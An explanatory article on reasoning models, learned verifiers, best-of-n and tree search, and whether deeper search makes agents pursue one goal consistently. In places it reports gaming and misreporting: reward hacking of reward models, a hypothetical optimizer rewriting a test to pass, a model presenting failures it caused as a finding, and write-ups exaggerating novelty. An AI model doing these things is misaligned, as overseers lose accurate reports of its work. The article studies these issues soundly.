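# Test-time reasoning in language models as search guided by learned evaluators, and whether it makes them more coherent in pursuing goals

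## Reasoning models, search and the question of goals

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading developers followed. The written reasoning often contains false starts, checks and changes of plan, so many researchers describe it as a search in which the model proposes steps, judges them and keeps the ones that look best.

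A chess program that searches further ahead reaches checkmate more reliably, and many of its moves make sense only as means to that end. Some writers on AI safety expect something similar from language models. They think that a model that searches longer, with an evaluator that covers more kinds of situations, should come to pursue one goal consistently across everything it does. If they are right, longer reasoning affects how consistently a model pursues a goal as well as how often it answers correctly.

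### From sampling to reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce text by sampling, a computer picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Because each pick is random, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

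A language model runs its network once for each new token, and each run does a fixed amount of computation. A model that must answer at once can therefore do very little computation on a hard problem. If it first writes down intermediate results, later runs can build on them. By 2022 researchers knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often improved the answers. The text a model writes in this way is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

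The training changed in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, gave few details of the method but reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It also reported that results kept improving both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question.

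Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. Each mathematics problem had a known result, which the model had to write in a fixed place. For code, the program ran the model's solution against test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The researchers rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and, separately, for putting its working between designated markers, but they did not grade the working itself.

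The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the *G* attempts earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, attempt *i* has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with each correct attempt scoring 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the correct attempts, including their working, more probable and the wrong ones less probable. It limits how much a single update can gain from any one attempt, and penalizes the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself. When all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

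The working therefore affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. If attempts that include a second check are right more often, training makes second checks more common. Over 10,400 training steps, the score of DeepSeek's model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Its responses grew longer as it improved, although the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, and accuracy and length both jumped when it did. In one trace from an intermediate version, the model squares both sides of an equation, gets an unwieldy fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation.

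DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without neural reward models, which are networks that learn to score responses. Its researchers had seen models in large-scale training exploit flaws in such networks to score well, a problem known as reward hacking. The finished R1 did need reward models, since nobody can check a friendly email or a short story against an answer key. The researchers used the reward models' preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

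Many reasoning models now have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low and high, that controls how much computation the same network uses on its trace. Researchers can use this setting to study the effect of longer thinking. Comparing o1 with an older model mixes that effect with the effect of different training, whereas comparing one model at two effort levels keeps the network fixed. Developers may still train a model to behave differently at each level, but this comparison comes closer than any other to isolating the effect of longer thinking.

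### Agents and their time horizons

An agent is a language model connected to a program, called the scaffold, that lets it act. The model writes a reasoning trace and then a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its token or time limit.

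METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of what agents can do. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

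METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a shorter doubling time of about 131 days for the period from 2023 on. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

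The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

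Much of this ability depends on the reasoning trace. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, tested models on 43 benchmarks without allowing them any trace. It estimates that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of 2026, can answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person roughly three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled only about once a year. The gap between three minutes and the many hours METR reports is very large, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the trace helps, because the benchmarks differ from METR's tasks and METR's agents also have tools.

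The gains are also uneven. Reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the progress in coding and mathematics to answers that a program can check. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models had improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

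A long time horizon shows that an agent can carry out an assignment that someone else has defined, but not what goals, if any, the agent has. It is also an imperfect sign of consistency. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

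### Propose, evaluate, select

Search here consists of three steps. A proposer produces candidates, which may be moves, sentences, plans or whole answers. An evaluator judges them. A rule then selects some to keep, and the process either stops or repeats from those. In the simplest case, an evaluator *V* gives each of the candidates *c*₁ to *c*ₙ a number, and the search returns the candidate with the highest *V*(*c*).

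The evaluator can be as simple as a vote count. An early way to get better answers from a language model was to sample many solutions to a mathematics problem and return the most common answer. Lecturers in a Stanford course on reinforcement learning (2026) report that this raised the score of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard benchmark, with the gain levelling off before 100 samples. The same method raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on the AIME. More samples do not help when the model produces some wrong answer more often than the right one.

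Such a search varies in depth and breadth. Depth is the amount of computation used for one decision, whether for more candidates, a longer trace or deeper lookahead. Breadth is the range of situations in which the evaluator's output is usable. Minerva's votes show that more depth helps little once the evaluator provides no further information.

A modern chess program separates its learned evaluator from its search. Given a position, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is likely to win. A tree search tries the suggested moves, then the likely replies, then the answers to those, and uses the estimates at the ends of these lines to choose the current move. Suppose one move wins a pawn and leads to a position that the network scores at +0.2, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Another move gives up a knight, and the network scores the resulting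 position at −0.4. A program that stops there takes the pawn. If it uses the same network but looks two moves further and finds that every reply to the sacrifice leads to a position worth +0.9, it gives up the knight.

Such lookahead can greatly improve performance. The Stanford lecturers give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which needed both its network and search during play to reach superhuman strength. The network alone was much weaker.

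Giving the chess program a thousand times more computation would make it better only at chess. Its evaluator can usefully assess only chess positions, so the program cannot judge whether someone is about to switch it off, however purposeful its play looks. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that touches on nearly every human activity, and it can produce a judgment about almost anything, though it is unclear how good those judgments are outside mathematics and code.

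It also lacks the chess program's separate search machinery. According to *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, OpenAI used no explicit search algorithm for o1. Training made the model better at an implicit search within its chain of thought, so proposals, judgments and decisions to backtrack all appear as ordinary text in a single trace. Developers can also build an explicit search around a language model, with a separate evaluator to score its candidates.

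### Optimizers and habits

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the underlying question its usual form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguished a system that has been optimized for something from one that itself optimizes for something. Training searches the possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that produce few errors or high rewards, but the resulting network need not search at all. For example, training finds an image classifier's parameters by search, but the classifier labels a photograph by running a fixed calculation, without comparing alternatives.

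Training might, however, produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training algorithm the base optimizer. They asked when training produces a mesa-optimizer and what objective it would have. The second question matters for safety because the network's objective can differ from the base optimizer's. Training favours networks that behave well on the training problems, and more than one objective can produce that behaviour.

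An agent might instead be a collection of habits. If its job is to repair a program that fails a test, training may have left it with tendencies to open the file mentioned in the error message, rerun the test after each change, and reread the instructions after two failed repairs. It has each tendency because that behaviour used to precede a reward. Together, these habits can get the agent through a long job without any representation of the job's purpose. An optimizer would compare its available actions by how well each served its objective. If the usual repairs failed, it might find an unusual solution, such as rewriting the test if its objective were only a passing test. The two would behave alike on familiar work, but in an unfamiliar situation the habits would lead to the wrong actions, while the optimizer would find a new way to reach the same result.

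Reasoning models make this distinction harder to draw because reinforcement learning has trained them to search. A model may search skilfully for the answer to each question without having any goal that lasts beyond that question. Or it may use the same standard to guide its search on every task, such as whether a grader will approve, in which case deeper search would serve that standard everywhere. Only the second kind of model would be coherent, in the sense of pursuing the same goal across steps, attempts and contexts.

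If more depth makes language-model agents less like collections of habits and more like optimizers with a single objective, an agent at high reasoning effort should be more consistent in what it pursues than the same agent at low effort. It should also more often take steps that are useful only as a means to some further end. Experimenters can test both predictions by varying depth.

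## Learned evaluators: what they judge and how far they reach

An evaluator takes a task *x* and a candidate response *c* and returns a verdict, *V*(*x*, *c*). The verdict may be a yes or no, a number, or a written critique that ends in a score. In training, the verdict serves as the reward. A reasoning model also judges its own steps as it writes, but it developed much of that judgement through training on an outside evaluator's rewards. If that evaluator missed some kind of mistake, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to notice it either.

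### Answer keys and human preferences

The simplest evaluator is an answer-checking program like the one that rewarded DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It needs an answer key but no training data. Because it ignores the working, a solution in which two mistakes cancel out earns the full reward. The program can also reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Some developers therefore have a language model decide whether an answer matches the key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based program with 13 such models on 168 test cases. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached 95.24% agreement. In training, using a strong model as the checker mattered most when the answers were hard to check.

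Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. It gives each response a score *r*, and in the usual method the predicted chance that people prefer *c*₁ to *c*₂ is

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,c_1) - r(x,c_2))}}$$

A response that a reward model scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so they have no natural zero or scale. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined a reward model with an answer checker in one training run, and had to divide the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them near the checker's scores of 0 and 1.

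A reward model can score a reply to any request, but it learns only what the people who compared replies noticed. If they did not look up the references in a reply, an invented reference may score as well as a real one.

### Whole solutions and single steps

Researchers can also train a network to predict whether a solution is correct, for use where no answer key is available. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2021 for school mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, describe the recipe. A language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program labels each solution *y* = 1 if its final answer is right and *y* = 0 if it is wrong. The verifier reads the question and the whole solution and outputs a probability *V* that the answer is right. Training minimizes

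$$-\big[\,y \log V + (1-y)\log(1-V)\,\big]$$

which is large when the verifier is confident and mistaken. After training it can score solutions to new problems.

A verifier trained only on whether final answers are correct gets one label per solution, however long the solution is. Some of its positive examples reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and its negative examples don't show where the mistake is. It may also learn to recognize a writing style that happened to go with correct answers. *AceMath* (2024) tries to prevent this by training its verifier on responses from a variety of models.

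Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used finer labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and the verifier learned to score each step. To get a single score for a solution, researchers often take the lowest step score. In mathematics, step-level verifiers usually beat whole-solution verifiers of the same type, and Lee and colleagues found the same when they trained both kinds on the same underlying networks.

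The step-by-step approach has trouble with long reasoning. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a sound step 1% of the time, independently at each step. A correct 5-step solution then passes 95% of the time, but a correct 50-step solution passes only 61% of the time. Training also usually assumes that every step after a mistake is wrong, whereas reasoning models often notice a mistake and recover. In the mathematics benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, 15.3% of the solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Step verifiers did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned this training assumption more thoroughly.

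### Verifiers that reason

All the learned verifiers described so far read a solution once and output a number. A verifier can instead write out its reasoning about the solution before giving a verdict. The simplest way to build such a verifier is to give a general language model a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, and ask it to grade the solution. This needs no special training data, but the model can miss whatever the rubric leaves out, and language models that haven't been trained as verifiers tend to be unreliable graders.

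Lee and colleagues trained such verifiers. They asked a reasoning model to write critiques of solutions whose correctness they already knew, threw away the critiques that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the verifier to imitate the rest. To score a new solution, the verifier writes several critiques, and the score is the average probability it gives to the word "Yes" at the end of each:

$$V(x,c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, c, v_i)$$

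where *v*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *M* critiques. With ten critiques, this took about 0.057 seconds per solution, against 0.0005 seconds for a verifier that outputs a number directly. The extra computation paid off. Among the four designs they tested, a reasoning verifier that judged whole solutions did best overall across 14 subjects.

Proofs are harder to judge than answers because there is no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious gaps. The team at DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The team used reinforcement learning to train a verifier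 to list a proof's faults and then give it a score *s*′. The reward for the score was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score.

Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score while listing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second evaluator, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's verdict. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Those quality figures also came from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

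Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the DeepSeek team could label new proofs without mathematicians. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults in them were real. If enough critiques with the lowest score passed the vote, the proof received that score. If no critique identified a real fault, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team found in spot checks that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

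*LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It labels a proof correct if the Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the ordinary-language steps match the formal ones. The verifier reads a theorem and the numbered steps of its proof, reasons in writing, and labels each step and the whole proof. It receives no reward if its overall verdict contradicts its step labels.

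Repeating the check is another way to use more computation on verification. The verification system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct. It scored 82.1 on the benchmark's Rough F1 measure, substantially above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning effort. If one reading catches a subtle flaw 30% of the time, eight independent readings catch it 94% of the time, but they also reject about a third of sound proofs if each reading wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time. Readings by one model are not fully independent, so repetition will not find a flaw that the model cannot recognize.

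### Judging one's own work

The DeepSeek team found that a model was markedly less critical of its own work than of others' work. When they prompted their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They changed this with a reward that covered both the proof and the self-assessment:

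$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

*R*_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_self is high when the model's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its account of the faults. Suppose the proof is worthless, with a score of 0. If the model claims a perfect 1, it earns nothing. If it admits the failure and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognizes as correct earns the full 1, so the model does best by finding its mistakes and repairing them before it submits. (The model earns nothing at all if it ignores the required format.)

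The trained model solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, and scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both results took very large amounts of computation, and mathematicians graded the proofs. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. The proofs of the problems it did solve passed all 64 of its own checks. So a model can learn to judge its own proofs well, provided its training includes reliable verdicts on them.

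Without such training, a more capable model is not necessarily a fairer judge of its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more so. One likely reason is that the same network produces and judges the work. If it lacks the knowledge to avoid a mistake, it often can't spot the mistake either, and it is also likely to rate highly the phrasing or approach it tends to produce.

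### From mathematics to other subjects

Most of the best verifiers were trained on mathematics, where labels are easy to get. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such verifiers work in other subjects. They had a small language model write solutions to about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects, then compared a simple majority vote among 16 solutions with a vote in which each solution counted in proportion to a verifier's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two verifiers that were trained on mathematics and score individual steps.

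| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 64.13 | 67.20 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.87 | 61.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.13 | 60.67 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.69 |
| Law | 35.93 | 37.24 | 36.28 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.87 | 49.40 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 44.70 | 45.17 |

The verifiers helped in mathematics and in subjects that use a lot of it, and hardly at all in the others. There were so few questions that the largest gain in mathematics was only about seven extra correct answers, and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gains in law, history and philosophy were less than one each. A verifier can learn to help more with law than the mathematics verifiers did. When Zeng and colleagues trained a verifier further on solutions from all 14 subjects, it improved on the majority vote in law by 7.9%.

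To get training labels in the other subjects, Zeng and colleagues had a larger language model label the steps, giving it definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer. They checked a small sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had accepted and 70% of those it had faulted. Agreement on the accepted solutions fell to 7% when the model wasn't given the definitions and the answer. It was a 2024 model and newer ones should do better, but its judgments on law and history depended on having the correct answer.

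Reasoning verifiers seem to carry over to new subjects better than verifiers that output only a number. Lee and colleagues trained each design on one subject at a time and compared it with the same design trained on all 14. The number-only verifiers did much worse when trained on one subject, while the reasoning verifiers did only slightly worse and sometimes better. The verifiers trained on all 14 subjects also worked on separate sets of medical and legal questions, where the reasoning ones again did better. A language model has already learned some law and medicine from pretraining, and it can use that knowledge when it writes a critique. These tests still used questions with definite answers, though.

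Yin and colleagues compared evaluators on both definite and open-ended tasks by training copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each. An answer checker rewarded one copy for correct answers to mathematics problems, and a preference reward model scored another copy's replies to ordinary chat requests. On a standard mathematics test, the two copies scored about the same, 79.8% and 79.2% respectively, up from 71.6% before training. On a benchmark of open-ended conversation, the copy trained with the answer checker won 29.9% of comparisons and the copy trained with the reward model won 61.2%, up from 4.3% before training. Another group's model, trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, won only 30.3%, so covering more subjects did not make up for a reward that depended only on the final answer.

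This evidence about the evaluators is indirect, because it measures what the models learned from them. A language model also judged the conversations, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. However, the difference persisted on a second benchmark when Yin and colleagues discounted length and formatting. The results suggest that preference data contain a good deal of information about correct reasoning as well as pleasant conversation, while an answer key contains little about conversation. On the hardest mathematics problems, the answer checker still did slightly better.

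### Work that nobody can check quickly

Some tasks have neither an answer key nor a quick way for people to tell good work from bad. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, agents running leading models wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. A paper could be bad because the model had too few good ideas or because it judged its ideas poorly, so the rejections alone do not show that the models' evaluators are at fault.

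Studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, come closer to separating the two. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then misjudged the results, presenting the failures it had caused as an important finding about the models it was testing.

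Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmarks.

Epoch chose these standards itself, so some of the shortfall on a chart or a research plan may be a matter of taste. But the failed runs in the pilot experiment were a plain error.

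A model's claims about its work can also be less accurate than its judgement of it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a new training method. The write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on existing ones. Researchers measuring self-judgement therefore need to look at a model's reasoning or choices as well as its reports.

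Tasks without an answer key also vary in how hard they are for models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better research questions. Textbooks explain the rules of study design at length, such as how to separate a cause from a coincidence, but there is much less written guidance on which questions are worth asking. If that explains the difference, the range of work an evaluator can judge depends on how clearly people have put the standards into words, as well as on whether a program can check them.

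### One standard or the standard that the context sets

An evaluator can give usable verdicts on many kinds of task either by applying one standard to all of them or by taking the standard from the context. The reward model that Yin and colleagues used applied one standard. In one of their runs, it scored both solutions to mathematics problems and replies to chat requests by estimating how much people would like them. DeepSeek's proof verifier takes its standard from the context. It receives a problem, a proof and a rubric, and with a different rubric the same network grades critiques of proofs instead. Its verdict has the form *V*(*x*, *c*, *s*), where *s* is the standard that applies on this occasion.

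An evaluator that estimates approval can look the same as one that applies a stated standard. People like a short answer when they have asked for one, so an evaluator that estimates approval will also seem to adapt to each request. Telling them apart requires a case in which approval and the standard disagree, such as a proof with a gap that the person grading it will not notice, judged under a rubric that requires complete rigour. The evaluator that estimates approval should accept the proof, and the one that applies the rubric should reject it if it finds the gap.

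A model that judged everything by approval would have the same aim in every task. If it instead took its standard from each task, its aim would change with the task, no matter how broad its evaluator was or how hard it searched. It would aim for rigour in a proof, clarity in a chart and whatever the sender wants in a business letter.

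## Best-of-n and tree search, and what they do to an evaluator's errors

When an ordinary program runs the search around a language model, the proposer, the evaluator and the selection rule are separate, so researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. This makes the setup well suited to studying what happens to an evaluator's mistakes as a search gets deeper.

### Best-of-n and majority voting

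The simplest such program, best-of-n, sends the same prompt to the model *n* times and returns the candidate that the evaluator scores highest.

Suppose each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the rest. All *n* are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Coverage is the chance that at least one of *n* samples is correct. If each sample independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of being correct, coverage is 10% for one sample, 65% for ten and 99% for 44. The accuracy of best-of-n equals its coverage only if the evaluator ranks a correct candidate first whenever there is one.

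Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% in at least one of up to 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

If *p* had been 0.159 on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Real problems differ in difficulty, so coverage grows much more slowly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching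 to a second small model, Google's Gemma-7B, would not have helped much, since it tended to fail on the same problems.

Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, needs no trained evaluator. When Iyengar applied it to the Llama samples, accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%, so on more than half of the problems the model found the right answer at least once but a wrong answer got more votes. The main attraction of voting is speed, because the samples can run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that voting could match the accuracy of one longer trace up to 1.6 times faster, although the longer trace used fewer tokens.

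### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n leaves the network unchanged but changes which outputs reach the user. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model writes output *y* with probability π(*y*), and best-of-n returns it with probability π⁽ⁿ⁾(*y*), the divergence is

$$D = \sum_y \pi^{(n)}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

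The expression on the right is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as the exact value. In their example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the evaluator prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first only if all *n* samples are the first, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as *n* increases. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice, as with long texts.

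The KL divergence of best-of-n's output distribution from the model's own grows slowly with *n*, because best-of-n cannot multiply the probability of any output by more than *n*. The divergence is at most 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for *n* = 60,000. Best-of-n can only return outputs the model could write without it, but it can make an output that the model writes once in a thousand attempts the most common result.

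### Searching step by step

Best-of-n scores only finished candidates, so it may spend compute finishing a solution that went wrong in the second line. Beam search scores partial solutions. It samples several possible first steps from the model, scores them with a step-level verifier and keeps the best few, which form the beam. It then samples several continuations of each and repeats the scoring and selection. With a beam of four and eight continuations of each, it scores 32 partial solutions at every step and discards 28.

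*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024), published a month before o1, compared search guided by step-level verifiers with having the model revise its answer over several attempts. Which method worked better depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the method and the amount of computation to suit the difficulty took less than a quarter of the computation that best-of-n needed. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, the small model could beat one 14 times larger with the same total computation.

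A beam discards a partial solution for good once its score falls behind. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to a neglected branch. In each round the program does four things:

1. It starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each level.
2. At the end of that path it asks the model for a new step.
3. The evaluator scores the result.
4. The program adds the score to the running average of every node on the path.

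The standard rule for choosing a branch, UCT, picks the branch *i* with the largest value of

$$Q_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where *Q*ᵢ is the average score found below that branch, *n*ᵢ the number of visits to it, *N* the number of visits to its parent, and *c* a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* = 1 and the program has visited a node 20 times, 15 of them through branch A, with an average score of 0.6, and 5 through branch B, with an average of 0.5. Branch A gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and branch B gets 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27, so the program tries B next, even though A looks better so far.

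A language model can always write one more continuation, so a search program has to decide when to stop adding branches. At each node, the method in *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) chooses between generating a new answer and developing an existing one. UCT cannot score an answer that the model has not written yet, so the method uses Thompson sampling instead. It estimates the range of scores that each option might produce, draws one score at random from each range, and follows the option with the highest draw.

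Beam search and tree search use the evaluator much more often than best-of-n does, and each score affects what the program computes next. If a step verifier overrates a certain kind of unsound step, a beam can fill up with solutions that contain it, and later scores can't bring back the sound solutions that were discarded. Tree search can recover, but only if the evaluator gives low scores to what follows from the bad step.

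### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Unit tests miss unusual inputs, and language-model judges pass plausible mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) examines such false positives. A program with a perfect verifier can keep sampling until an answer passes, but with an imperfect verifier the first answer to pass may be wrong, and the best number of attempts is often small.

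Iyengar worked out the limit exactly for a program that picks at random among the candidates a verifier accepts. Let τ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample passes with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the program returns a correct answer with probability

$$S_n = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which rises towards 1 as *n* grows. The fraction is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and more samples do not change it.

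When correct answers are rare, even a small rate of false acceptance produces many wrong answers among those that pass. With *p* = 0.1, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones limits success to 69%, regardless of the number of samples. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If these accepted every correct program, the formula would limit success to 13%, 18% and 31%, respectively.

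Adding judges does not always help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among the judges will accept such answers more reliably than one judge does. Extra votes lower the limit whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

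The proposer and the verifier can also share a mistake. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a selector chose among them using model-written tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the HumanEval+ benchmark, the selector chose a wrong program over an available correct one on 12.0% of tasks, up from 4.7% without the misleading sentence. When the sentence was present, the model wrote fewer tests with inputs that contradicted it.

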